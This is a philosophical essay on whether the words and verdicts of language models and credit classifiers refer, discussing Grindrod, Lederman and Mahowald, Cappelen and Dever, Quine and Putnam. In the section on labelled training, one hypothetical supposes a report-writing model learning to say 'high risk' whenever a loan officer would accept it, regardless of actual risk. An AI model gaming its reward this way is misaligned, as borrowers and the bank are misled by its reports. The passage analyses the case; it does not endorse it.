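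Grindrod thinks much of the debate has applied the wrong kind of theory. Some metasemantic theories explain how states of mind get their content, and others explain how public words do. A model that has only learned to predict text does poorly by the standards of the first kind, because engineers could train it on an invented language whose words refer to nothing, and it would probably become just as good at predicting that language.

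Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, reached a similar conclusion about language models because they perform only linguistic tasks. He was more hopeful about chatbots. He treated their lack of perception as incomplete understanding, like that of Burge's patient, and thought this needn't stop them from sharing our concepts. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his view. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that a later stage of training can supply the missing connection to the world, because people then reward the model for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively small stage would make the difference, when models already produce impressive text without it.

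Theories of public words require less of the individual user, and Grindrod applies two of them to language models. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the bearer of a name and can recognise it, from the consumers, who rely on information the producers put into circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, because it has stored the kind of information associated with each name and can use it flexibly. This seems a fair description of what models do. But Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, largely because a name can have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the later course of a conversation might settle which bearer a name refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that the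 requirement is essential.

Ruth Millikan's theory never had that part. On her view, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and hearers together. Statements, for example, give hearers true beliefs often enough to be worth making and believing. A new use of a word has meaning if this usefulness helps to explain why the word has appeared again. Such usefulness doesn't help to explain the ants' trail. But a model has learned from its training text the conditions under which people use each word, and this guides what it produces. Grindrod argues only that a respectable theory can count a model's words as meaningful without attributing intentions to the model, not that Evans or Millikan is right. He admits that words like "that" need more work, since theories that do without intentions tend to rely on pointing or tone of voice.

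Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill give the sceptics a different answer, explaining meaning through the relations between concepts. On this approach, a model that reasons correctly with "and" means what we mean by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND-gate in an electrical circuit has the same structure. They conclude that the structure amounts to the concept *and* only if the items it joins already have content. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right about "and", their account does not explain why "Peano" refers to one mathematician and not another.

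### Models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. On this view, it passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions. Its words can still have derivative reference, meaning that they refer because somebody's earlier words did. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and so does the name on every photocopy of the page, even one made by accident.

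Language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. Their first program copies single words at random from a large body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", this isn't a statement about him, because the words came together only by chance. Another program swaps the names in an existing sentence and so produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

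Lederman and Mahowald suggest that whether a program's output has derivative meaning depends on whether the program transmits intelligibility. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish, so their new sentences can have derivative meaning.

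Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what would happen if the training text came from a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. The model would end up with the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that it responds to the statistics of the text and not to whether the text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in that language, and they agree that photocopies have meaning, which they explain by saying that a copier preserves the text. The disagreement is then about how much a text can be rearranged and still keep the meaning it inherited, and the program that swaps names suggests that some rearranging is possible.

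Newly coined names are a bigger problem for the comparison with libraries. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A model might also draw a new picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, and then even the things named would be new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't tested it thoroughly.

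If these names do refer, and the model is only a library, then people must supply the reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Their main doubt |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during training | Models that skipped this stage can probably do the task too |
| The model's builders | Of two identical models, one built as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are, only the chatbot's words would refer |
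| The person who wrote the prompt | A program that strings words together at random could have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader can make equal sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand |

They consider the reader the most promising of the four candidates, but the builders may be a better one than they allow. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that no one has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. Wheeler defends this option for language models, arguing that a thermostat's display can state a truth because its designers built it to, and that ChatGPT's designers built it to give true answers. Anyone who accepts that a fuel gauge represents fuel because an engineer made it for that purpose can probably also accept that two identical models differ in what their words mean if their builders had different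 purposes.

The model may also not be a library. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. If they do, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false.

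It is less clear how much this one example adds. A reader can tell from the facts alone that they fit Robespierre, so the text doesn't show that the model had settled on him before describing him. Asking the model further questions, especially about details the text left out, would be a better test.

### Reference as a profile

Rhee thinks both sides oversimplify reference by treating each word as if it were tied to one thing. He proposes that reference works through a "profile", a structured set of ways to describe a thing, recognise it, reason about it, tell it apart from others and correct mistakes about it. If one speaker connects Paris with a childhood trip and another with the Louvre, they can still talk about the same city because they can correct each other and both distinguish it from Paris, Texas.

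A model has no childhood trips to Paris to draw on, but people's dealings with the city have left traces throughout the text it learns from. A model that connects the Louvre with Paris and not with Berlin has absorbed some of those traces. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language and is made up differently from ours. If so, a yes-or-no answer to whether models refer "as we do" would miss much of what is interesting.

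An advantage of the proposal is that researchers can test how well a model distinguishes two cities. As an account of what reference depends on, it has difficulty explaining how Luke refers to Peano despite having hardly any profile of him. Rhee accepts that a chain of earlier uses may keep a word connected to its referent, and offers profiles to explain how a speaker or model then uses the word appropriately in context. Profiles therefore seem to have more to do with understanding, which can be better or worse, than with whether a word refers at all.

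### Images, web searches and actions

The argument from form assumes that a model learns only from text. Many current systems also take in images, search the web and carry out tasks, so the assumption is false for them. How much this matters depends on why someone doubts that models' words refer to things in the world.

A photograph of an elm isn't a realisation of language, so a system that learns from such photographs has a causal connection to elms that doesn't run entirely through what people have said about them. The octopus had no such connection. People's captions are still a major source of the link between the photographs and the word "elm", so the word's reference may depend on the community as much as before. Images make no difference to the reference of "Aristotle". Koch's claim that models have no perceptual capacities is out of date now that models accept images, but his argument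 never required them to perceive.

Images matter more to Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers of naming practices. A system that can recognise a user's dog in new photographs and tell people things they didn't know about it has begun to do what Evans's producers do. Images can also help with pronouns. If a user uploads a picture of one woman and the system writes "She is wearing red glasses", the woman in the picture is the obvious candidate for the referent of "she". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that an intention is still needed to make her the referent.

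A web search mostly gives a model more text, so it does little to answer someone who thinks that text is not enough. But it does let a model pick up a name from a single page after training, much as Luke did.

Butlin originally excluded language models because they perform only linguistic tasks, a reason that may not apply to systems that can act. A system asked to book a train to Paris fails if it buys a ticket to the wrong town. If its training rewards successful bookings, its internal states may acquire a function that involves the city itself, which is the kind of function Coelho Mollo and Millière were looking for. Grindrod's objection that such training is only a small addition is weaker than it was in 2024, because companies now rely much more on training models to complete tasks.

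Action also gives interpretationists more behaviour to explain with beliefs and intentions. It is also harder to maintain that a model could at most intend to predict the next token when its training rewards more than prediction. None of this affects Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other premise, that a word has no meaning on a given occasion without an intention behind it. Someone who accepts that premise will want to know whether anything inside the system amounts to an intention to talk about Paris.

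## Extending theories of human reference to AI systems

Philosophers who say that words refer only when there is an intention behind them have concluded this from studying people. Cappelen and Dever think that externalist theories of reference are broadly right but too specific to human speakers. People perceive things, give them names and intend to use words as other speakers do. Theories of human reference include all this, though some of it may be unique to people and unnecessary for reference. Cappelen and Dever try to remove the specifically human details and keep the rest, and they call the result de-anthropocentrized externalism.

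Cappelen and Dever's main example is "Lucie is high risk," a verdict that the bank's network, SmartCredit, might print about the mortgage applicant. If this means what it seems to mean, a theory has to explain why "high risk" is about a property of borrowers, why "Lucie" is about the applicant, and how the two combine into a claim that can be true or false. They adapt a different theory for each part.

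### How far to abstract

Kripke held that a name gets its reference through a baptism and keeps it because speakers intend to preserve it. In a more general version of this theory, some event or process connects an output to a thing or property (called anchoring), and another process passes that connection on to later uses. This version doesn't require people or intentions, so it could be true of a neural network.

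A theory of reference can be too general. The theory that an output refers to whatever it is suitably related to would cover every system but explain nothing. SmartCredit's outputs are related to both Lucie's income and the bank's electricity supply, and the theory gives us no way to determine which relation is suitable.

It is hard to know which features of human reference are peculiar to humans. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, takes the speaker's intention to be an essential part of Kripke's explanation, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that externalism never did away with it. On their reading, a theory that leaves out the speaker's intention is a new theory, and Kripke's examples can't be assumed to support it. Cappelen and Dever need an independent reason to think that their more general version is still a theory of reference. They look for one in the principle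 that maximising the interpreters' knowledge is what makes any theory of this kind right.

### Anchoring "high risk" by training

On Cappelen and Dever's account, training on old files with labels such as "high risk" anchors what SmartCredit's outputs refer to. Roughly, the output "high risk" refers to the property that distinguishes files with that label from the others, because training on those files is why the network now prints "high risk" when it does.

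Suppose, though, that three people were wrongly labelled high risk. The property of being high risk then fails to match three of the labels, while the property of being either high risk or one of those three people matches them all. If SmartCredit's output expressed whichever property best matched the labels, it would express the second, which is absurd. Similarly, a few lumps of fool's gold among the first samples wouldn't have changed what "gold" refers to. The theory therefore has to tolerate some error, and it is hard to say how much. Three mistakes in a million files surely make no difference, but if the assessors had mislabelled a third of the files because they distrusted people from one part of town, the output might well be about something other than risk.

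A more plausible rival is the property of seeming high risk to an assessor. The labels record what human assessors thought, so this property matches all of them, including the mistakes. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, observes that what counts as a right answer for such a system ultimately depends on what its trainers took to be true. A bank could avoid relying on assessors' opinions by labelling files according to whether the borrower later repaid, but it would then have no labels for the applicants it had turned down.

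The programmers could also train the network on made-up applicants. If a baptism requires a real sample, these files can't anchor the network's outputs, since the applicants don't exist. Yet a network trained on well-designed invented files might assess real people just as well, and it would be odd if its outputs meant nothing only because the files were invented. So anchoring can't always require causal contact with people who have the property. Kripke allowed a name to be introduced with a description, and training on invented files is perhaps closer to that. The outputs would then be connected to high-risk borrowers through the programmers, who have to know what such borrowers are like.

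### Two ways of scoring a mistake

Training requires a rule for how heavily to penalise each error. Cappelen and Dever compare two common ones. The Brier score squares the error, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Suppose an applicant really is high risk, and one network gave this a probability of 0.01 while another gave it 0.001.

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score, one outcome | Brier score, both outcomes | Log loss (base 10) |
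|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

The book's formula covers one outcome, but its worked figures add the errors for "high risk" and "low risk", which doubles the score. With either version, the second network's penalty is less than 2% larger than the first's, but its log loss is 50% larger. Training with log loss therefore discourages near-certain but wrong verdicts much more strongly. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the choice of score can affect which property the network's output is about, even when the files and labels are the same.

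The trouble with this example is that the two scores agree about what an ideal network would do. Take all the applicants with a certain kind of file, and suppose that a fraction *p* of them are high risk and that the network gives each of them the probability *q*. With the one-outcome form, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the network, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The average log loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest where *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), so again *q* = *p*. A network that could learn the true probability for every kind of file would produce the same outputs under either score.

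The scores can favour different networks only when a network can't get everything right and has to trade one error against another. Imagine that half the applicants have a 2% chance of being high risk and the other half a 50% chance, and that a small network can be set up in only two ways:

- Setting A gives the first group 0.0001, which is far too confident, and gets the second group exactly right.
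- Setting B gets the first group exactly right and gives the second group 0.6.

Setting A adds about 0.0004 to the best possible Brier score for the group it gets wrong, and setting B adds 0.01, so A does better on the Brier score. B does better on log loss, where it adds about 0.009 and A adds 0.037.

Real networks never fit perfectly, so cases like this do arise. But networks A and B probably don't mean different things by "high risk". Training pushed both towards the same probabilities, so it is more natural to say that they are about the same property and make different mistakes. Cappelen and Dever could get a difference in reference only by saying that an output refers to whatever property the network's verdicts actually match, and then no verdict could be wrong.

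A scoring rule with a different target would make their point better. If the bank multiplied the squared error by ten for applicants who really were high risk, the best output for a group in which one in ten is high risk would be about 0.53. That number no longer estimates the proportion who are high risk, and it might be about the bank's losses instead.

### Copies, retraining and drift

Suppose the bank copies SmartCredit's weights onto a second computer. The copy itself was never trained, but its "high risk" presumably means what the original's does. Here copying replaces a new speaker's intention to use a word as others do, which is the kind of replacement that Cappelen and Dever's method calls for. If a network had the same weights by chance, an externalist should say that its outputs mean nothing, like the sentence that Mandelkern and Linzen's ants accidentally trace in the sand.

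Retraining makes it harder to say what a network's output is about. Cappelen and Dever discuss duck-detecting networks that get further training. If programmers show such a network a few new pictures of ducks, its output is still about ducks. But if they spend a month rewarding it only for picking out geese, its output will end up being about geese, whatever word appears on the screen. Somewhere in between, the output must have switched from ducks to geese or not been definitely about either, and no single adjustment to the weights looks like a new baptism.

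They also describe a cancer detector that changes its own categories. Suppose it started from doctors' labels but has since stopped classifying some slow-growing tumours as cancer and begun classifying some other growths as cancer. It could have discovered more about cancer, as oncologists did when they revised their own classifications, or it could now be tracking something else, perhaps whatever shortens patients' lives. For oncologists, the intention to keep talking about the same disease helps to decide between these descriptions, but the detector may have no such intention. Inspecting its weights will show how its verdicts changed, but not whether the change was a correction.

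The theory's implications depend on which model of human reference one starts from. If the original training permanently fixes reference, the detector's output still refers to cancer, and its new results may be wrong. If reference follows the current source of information, the output probably now refers to something else. A hospital needs to know which model applies, because under the first it should check the new results against biopsies, while under the second a biopsy could show that a growth isn't cancer without showing that the detector was wrong.

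### Whom the verdict is about

Kripke's account is harder to adapt for "Lucie". SmartCredit's task is to classify files, and a separate program may copy the applicant's name from the form onto the printout. Nobody taught the network the name, so no chain of speakers leads to the network. Cappelen and Dever turn instead to mental files, an idea developed by François Recanati and others. On this view, a person who thinks about an object keeps something like a folder on it. What the folder is about depends on where its information comes from, so a folder full of mistakes about Gödel can still be about Gödel.

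For Recanati, a folder depends on an epistemically rewarding relation, which is a relation to a thing that lets the thinker gain information about it. Seeing the thing is the standard example. SmartCredit can't see Lucie, but it receives her payment and tax records through the bank's computers, and Cappelen and Dever's generalised version of the account would count this as an epistemically rewarding relation.

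Files often contain information from several sources, and Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. If another customer's late payment is recorded in Lucie's file by mistake, the file is still about Lucie and contains an error. If a mix-up filled almost the whole file with the other customer's payments, the file might be about that customer instead. In that case, the statement the bank sends Lucie would be true, but it would be about the other customer.

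For Evans, dominance depends on a person's reasons for being interested in the thing as well as on the amount of information. The bank opened this file to decide about the woman who signed the application, which is a good reason to say that the verdict is a false statement about Lucie after all. But this brings in the purposes of people outside the system, and Mścisławski reports that the book's discussion of names also ends up relying on such purposes. What an output is about therefore depends partly on the aims of whoever interprets it.

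On Evans's account, a name's reference can change without anyone deciding to change it. In his example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves a Scottish village. Some fifty years later, a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old villagers who remember Turnip think he has come back. They call the hermit "Turnip", and younger villagers pick up the name. As long as the old villagers would say "That isn't Turnip after all" if they learned the truth, they are still referring to the youth and saying false things about him. Once they have died and nearly everything the others associate with the name comes from the hermit, the name can become his.

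Something similar could happen at the bank if it gave a former customer's account number to a new customer and forgot to empty the file. At first the verdicts under that number would be mistaken, and whether they were about the former customer or the new one would depend on how much weight the bank's purpose has. After ten years of new payments, they would surely be about the new customer.

Separate files also help with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that a famous boxer would be the dominant source for everyone called Muhammad. The bank's file on a customer of that name contains the customer's payments and nothing about boxing. A language model starts a conversation without such a file, because what it has learned about every Muhammad is spread over the same weights. The details in a particular conversation may serve as a file, but anyone defending the theory then has to explain when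 those details outweigh everything the model learned in training.

### What makes it a claim about her

Even if "Lucie" refers to Lucie and "high risk" refers to a property, a list of the two expressions isn't a claim about her, so it is neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever adopt the view, defended by Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, that a sentence represents the world only because somebody predicates, that is, applies a property to an object. They then need to explain what makes an act one of predication.

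They hypothesize that a human mental act is predication because of its function, which is to produce judgements that guide action. SmartCredit's classifications have a comparable function, since the bank built and trained the system to produce verdicts that would guide its lending. Mścisławski thinks a great strength of this proposal is that it doesn't depend on the architecture, so nobody has to find a neuron that performs the predication.

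However, SmartCredit guides the bank's actions, whereas a person's judgements guide their own. This difference matters less if functions can come from design, since a fuel gauge is designed to guide somebody else's driving. A bigger problem is that functions change. If the bank starts using the same outputs to decide whom to send advertisements, it's not obvious whether SmartCredit still classes people as high risk or now classes them as poor prospects.

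A speaker can also predicate a property of something without asserting that it has the property. Someone who says "If Lucie is high risk, the bank will refuse her" applies the property of being high risk to Lucie without claiming that she has it, and a network might do something similar at an intermediate step. Cappelen and Dever treat whether an AI system can commit itself to a claim as a separate question, and they outline research on it. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category even for people.

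### Systems trained without labels

SmartCredit is a classifier, and its programmers labelled each training file with the right answer. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next token of a text. If that token counts as the label, the texts labelled "elm" have in common only that "elm" comes next. By analogy with SmartCredit, the model's word "elm" would then be about texts rather than trees.

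This is a good reason to think that anchoring by training doesn't carry over to language models. The other half of the generalised theory, on which a connection can pass from earlier uses to later ones, fits them better. People anchored "elm" to elms long before language models existed, so a model's training has to preserve that connection, as copying SmartCredit's weights did. The word-copying programs that Lederman and Mahowald describe suggest that this can happen mechanically.

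Mandelkern and Linzen contrast their position with Cappelen and Dever's in that they think the standard externalist theories are already plausible for language models without adjustment. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a model trained on human writing inherits words that already have a use, whereas Cappelen and Dever's example, a credit classifier, has to get its content in some other way.

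Ostertag's argument that a word's history alone doesn't fix its reference shows what labelled training can add to that history. Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. A good answer has to cite something true of H2O and false of oxygen. The word's history doesn't provide this, since every sample of H2O that people have ever called "water" also contained oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't easily help either. Chemists sometimes use "water" for ordinary samples and sometimes for something more precise when isotopes matter, so a theory would have to explain which of their uses the rest of us defer to.

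Labelled samples would solve part of this problem for a network trained to recognise water. If the samples included air labelled "not water", training would penalise the network for responding to oxygen. Tracing a word back to its first use can't rule out oxygen in this way. But the labels won't separate properties that occur together in every training sample.

Text contains no samples of air, but people write different things about water and oxygen, and a model learns to use the words differently. Explaining reference partly by this difference in use goes beyond a word's history. Rhee, who worries that history alone makes reference look too thin, would presumably welcome the addition.

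Reinforcement learning raises the problem of the assessors' labels again. Suppose a bank trains a language model to write credit reports and rewards it whenever a loan officer accepts one. The model may learn to write "high risk" whenever an officer would accept it, whether or not the loan is risky. If the reward depends instead on whether loans are repaid, the phrase is connected much more directly to real risk. An account of anchoring by training should therefore focus on what the reward measures rather than on training in general.

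The reward can also change while a system is in use. Cappelen and Dever discuss changing feedback in their final chapter and conclude that philosophers will need to know more about the technical details. A language model adds a complication, because its words already have meanings before the rewards begin. For example, the bank's staff might call customers "high risk" when they are likely to move to another bank, and reward the model for using the phrase this way. A new employee would notice the jargon and adopt it at work. For the model, the phrase's inherited meaning and the new training link it to different properties. Cappelen and Dever's theory includes both sources of content but does not specify how to weigh them. A customer who reads the report will take "high risk" in its ordinary sense and be misled.

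Cappelen and Dever's account of predication transfers most easily, because a function doesn't have to come from labels. A model that books trains or approves loans uses its classifications to guide what it does next, so it is closer to the human case than SmartCredit, their example of a credit-scoring system.

### Reviews and replies

Nikhil Mahant's review of the book in *Philosophical Quarterly* describes its essential premise as the claim that neural networks' outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this appearance is misleading, and anyone who agrees will not accept an explanation of it as evidence that the outputs have those contents. Cappelen and Dever don't treat the appearance as proof. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they repeat the book's warning that a system may print "Lucie is high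 risk" without its output meaning that, and say it would take a controversial argument to establish that it does. They add that GPT-3's sentences have English grammar, but that this doesn't guarantee English meanings.

Mahant also says that the book makes high-level observations about how a theory of AI content should proceed. This seems fair, since a finished theory would have to give definite answers in the cases of the mislabelled files and the retrained duck detectors, and Cappelen and Dever leave several of those answers open.

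Mścisławski praises the book's clarity but objects that it never defines content. A rough idea is probably enough to discuss Lucie's case, but a definition would help in deciding whether critics who call outputs meaningless are denying the same thing that Cappelen and Dever assert. He also objects that the book leaves its ontology unstated and assumes that AI systems are products of intentional design while human beings are not. The theory depends little on this assumption, since it allows functions to arise with or without intentional design.

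Mścisławski's more serious complaint is that the book changes methods without sufficient reason. When Kripke's approach runs into trouble, the book moves on to mental files and then to functions, and he can't tell whether the earlier tools have failed for good or only need more research. Cappelen and Dever address this in the book by treating the theories they adapt as illustrations of a method, and they don't expect every part of a sentence to get its content in the same way. A separate theory for predication is reasonable, because a causal chain can lead back to high-risk borrowers but there is no sample of predication for one to lead back to. Separate theories are less convincing for "Lucie" and "high risk", where the two can disagree about the same case, as they do about the cancer detector.

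The book considers a more radical alternative, that outputs have no content and serve only as evidence. A bank can use a barometer without deciding what its readings mean, and perhaps it could use SmartCredit in the same way. Cappelen and Dever reply that past agreement between outputs and facts may be a coincidence, so it doesn't justify trust in new cases. They point to very slightly altered images that a person would classify as before but a network misclassifies. This doesn't seem decisive, since engineers can test how reliable a network is on new cases without deciding what its outputs mean. Their stronger reply is that Lucie wants reasons for the decision, and a reason has content. If the bank says the network's outputs are only evidence, it can't also tell her that the network turned her down because her income was low, unless something in the network is about her income.

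Cappelen and Dever have since changed their view of the systems themselves. Their 2024 paper suggests that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and have states that resemble beliefs only by analogy. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues instead that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. It starts from what the models observably do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and rejects arguments that begin with the details of the computation. If it is right, such a model could intend to use "Peano" as its community does, and Kripke's theory might apply to it with much less revision. The 2021 theory would still be needed for a credit classifier that only sorts files.

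## Choosing among interpretations that fit the same evidence

Even after a credit classifier has sorted borrowers for years, its behaviour may not determine what its outputs refer to. In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the general problem with a story that *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies to AI models. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "joined rabbit parts" or "short stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions, because both are present wherever there is a rabbit.

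Asking the speaker questions may not settle which translation is right. Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks whether this is the same gavagai, and gets a yes. Since an ear and a foot are different parts, the answer rules out "rabbit part" as a translation, but only if the linguist has translated "same" correctly. If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that reference is indeterminate, meaning that nothing makes one of these translations right and the others wrong. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that the speaker's behaviour doesn't decide between them. SmartCredit raises the same problem on a small scale. Each applicant has one file, so the pattern of outputs doesn't show whether "high risk" classifies people or files.

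### Swapping Lucie and Simon

Putnam showed with his permutation argument that the reference of a language's words can vary even if the truth value of every sentence stays fixed.

Suppose a tiny language has names for two people, Lucie and Simon, and the predicate "is high risk", which applies to Lucie but not to Simon. The swapped interpretation below exchanges the two people both in what the names refer to and in what the predicate applies to.

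| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Lucie" refers to | Lucie | Simon |
| "Simon" refers to | Simon | Lucie |
| "is high risk" applies to | Lucie only | Simon only |
| "Lucie is high risk" | True | True |
| "Simon is high risk" | False | False |

Longer sentences keep their truth values as well. Call the swap *s*, so that *s*(Lucie) = Simon and *s*(Simon) = Lucie. A predicate that ordinarily applies to the members of a set *F* now applies to the members of *s*(*F*), the set we get by applying *s* to each member of *F*. Because *s* never sends two people to the same place, *s*(*a*) is in *s*(*F*) exactly when *a* is in *F*, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. If *F* is the set of high-risk people, "Someone is high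 risk" keeps its truth value because *s*(*F*) has a member exactly when *F* does. For a relation such as "owes money to", we apply *s* to both people in each pair. The same reasoning works for any number of things and any one-to-one reshuffling of them.

New evidence won't reveal the swap either. Suppose that, on the swapped interpretation, "is high risk" applies to a person exactly when the other member of the pair is high risk. If Lucie pays off her debts and is no longer high risk, the predicate stops applying to Simon on that interpretation, and "Lucie is high risk" becomes false on both interpretations at the same time.

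An obvious objection is that "Lucie" refers to Lucie because she, not Simon, is the source of the bank's records under that name. Putnam replied, as *Einleitung [Introduction]* (2025), a German introduction to his papers, explains, that any theory added to pin down the interpretation has several interpretations of its own, and so on without end. The word "source" could be reinterpreted along with the rest. The usual answer to Putnam is that for "Lucie" to refer to Lucie, the records have to actually come from her, whatever anyone's theory says about sources. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why this relation fixes reference when countless others connect the same words to other things.

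*Concept Alignment* concludes from Quine's story that we should judge whether people and models such as ChatGPT understand each other by whether they share a conceptual structure, rather than by how skilfully they use language. Structure may well be a better test than fluency, but it can't determine what the terms refer to by itself, because the swap preserves every relation between them.

A different response is to stop looking for a theory. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), which is about reference in mathematics, discusses Charles Parsons's view that speakers can state what their words refer to only by using those same words. On this view, "27" refers to 27, and there is nothing to add. This might satisfy someone wondering about her own language, but the bank needs to know whether the "Lucie" on SmartCredit's printout is the same word as the bank's own "Lucie".

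### Truth, naturalness and knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides Davidson's principle of charity into coherence, which requires the speaker's beliefs to fit together rationally, and correspondence, which requires them to fit the world. Charity rules out many bad interpretations, but it can't rule out one that swaps what the words refer to while keeping exactly the same sentences true.

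David Lewis added a preference for interpretations that refer to natural properties, the most natural being those that physics discovers. Being high risk isn't very natural, but being paired with someone who is high risk is even less so, so Lewis's preference favours the ordinary interpretation. However, most of what people talk about is far from physics. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* repeats Chomsky's example that seawater contains more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet people call the seawater "water" and not the tea. Chomsky thought that human interests decide such matters. Physics doesn't settle what counts as creditworthy either. A preference for natural properties might even favour reading SmartCredit's verdicts as being about the size of people's incomes, which is at least a simple quantity.

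Williamson proposes choosing the interpretation on which a person knows the most. Cappelen and Dever use an example to show how this differs from Davidson's view. Alex has formed beliefs through dealings with Bea, but most of them are false of Bea and, by coincidence, true of Ceres, a stranger to Alex. If the best interpretation were the one with the most true beliefs, Alex would be thinking about Ceres, which is hard to accept. Maximising knowledge picks Bea instead, because Alex may know a few things about Bea but can't know anything about Ceres by coincidence.

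Kripke's picture gives this verdict, and Williamson's principle suggests why. Causal contact matters to reference because it is how people usually come to know about particular things. The principle also handles the swap fairly well. A clerk who has read Lucie's file and never heard of Simon knows something about Lucie and nothing about him. But a clerk who knows both customers, and knows that Lucie is high risk, can easily work out that Simon's counterpart in the swap is high risk. For that clerk, the principle may not favour either interpretation, so I expect a defender of Williamson would also need some of Lewis's preference for less contrived properties.

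### Whose knowledge should count

Cappelen and Dever keep Williamson's emphasis on knowledge, but on their version the right interpretation of a system's outputs is the one that gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting them, rather than to the system. They make this change because AI systems may not be the kind of thing that can know anything, a point they repeat in their paper on alien content. If SmartCredit knows nothing on any interpretation, maximising its knowledge can't favour one over another. Davidson's method has a similar problem, since it requires the system to have beliefs and desires. But people do learn things from SmartCredit, and they built it for that purpose.

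The change gives Cappelen and Dever a meta-metasemantic principle, one that explains why a particular theory of what fixes content is right for a given kind of speaker or system. Their example is human names, which people use to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things that they track only imperfectly. Names do this better if a causal chain fixes their reference than if each speaker's own descriptions do, because people with different and partly mistaken descriptions can still pool what they learn. Similar reasoning could explain why training should anchor SmartCredit's outputs.

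Lederman and Mahowald object that the principle counts too many things as meaningful. It rightly excludes a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, because the wind is too random for anyone to learn from it. But a frog could evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds just like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about tomorrow's weather from the frog, so the principle seems to imply that the croak has linguistic meaning.

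Cappelen and Dever could reply that the principle is used to choose between theories of reference, not to assign meanings directly. No chain of uses connects the frog to English speakers, and nobody trained it on examples of rain, so the theories the principle supports wouldn't give its croak the meaning of the English word "rain". The croak might still represent rain, the way a visual state represents a snake, if it evolved to warn other frogs of rain. This is a good reply, but it limits how much users can contribute to the meaning of any particular output.

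### Two users and a persistent mistake

Suppose the bank sells SmartCredit's verdicts to a letting agency. The bank wants to know who will fail to repay a loan and the agency wants to know who will fall behind on rent. The verdicts predict both. If the right interpretation is the one that teaches the user the most, "Lucie is high risk" seems to be about loans at the bank and about rent at the agency. The same sentence could then be true at one and false at the other. Cappelen and Dever accept something like this, since they let users' plans help decide an output's content.

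They could point out that human speech is often like this. "Risky" means one thing in a conversation about mortgages and another in one about mountaineering. But a human speaker usually helps determine which meaning applies, whereas here the users decide, and Lucie, who is neither the speaker nor a user, may not know which claim she should dispute.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that content becomes hopelessly relative if it depends on particular interpreters' interests. If a lion could speak, its interests would differ from ours, and a correct interpretation would have to respect the lion's. This objection is convincing for lions, but it is weaker against interpreting SmartCredit by its users' interests, because SmartCredit has no evident interests of its own. It would have more force if the system pursued goals.

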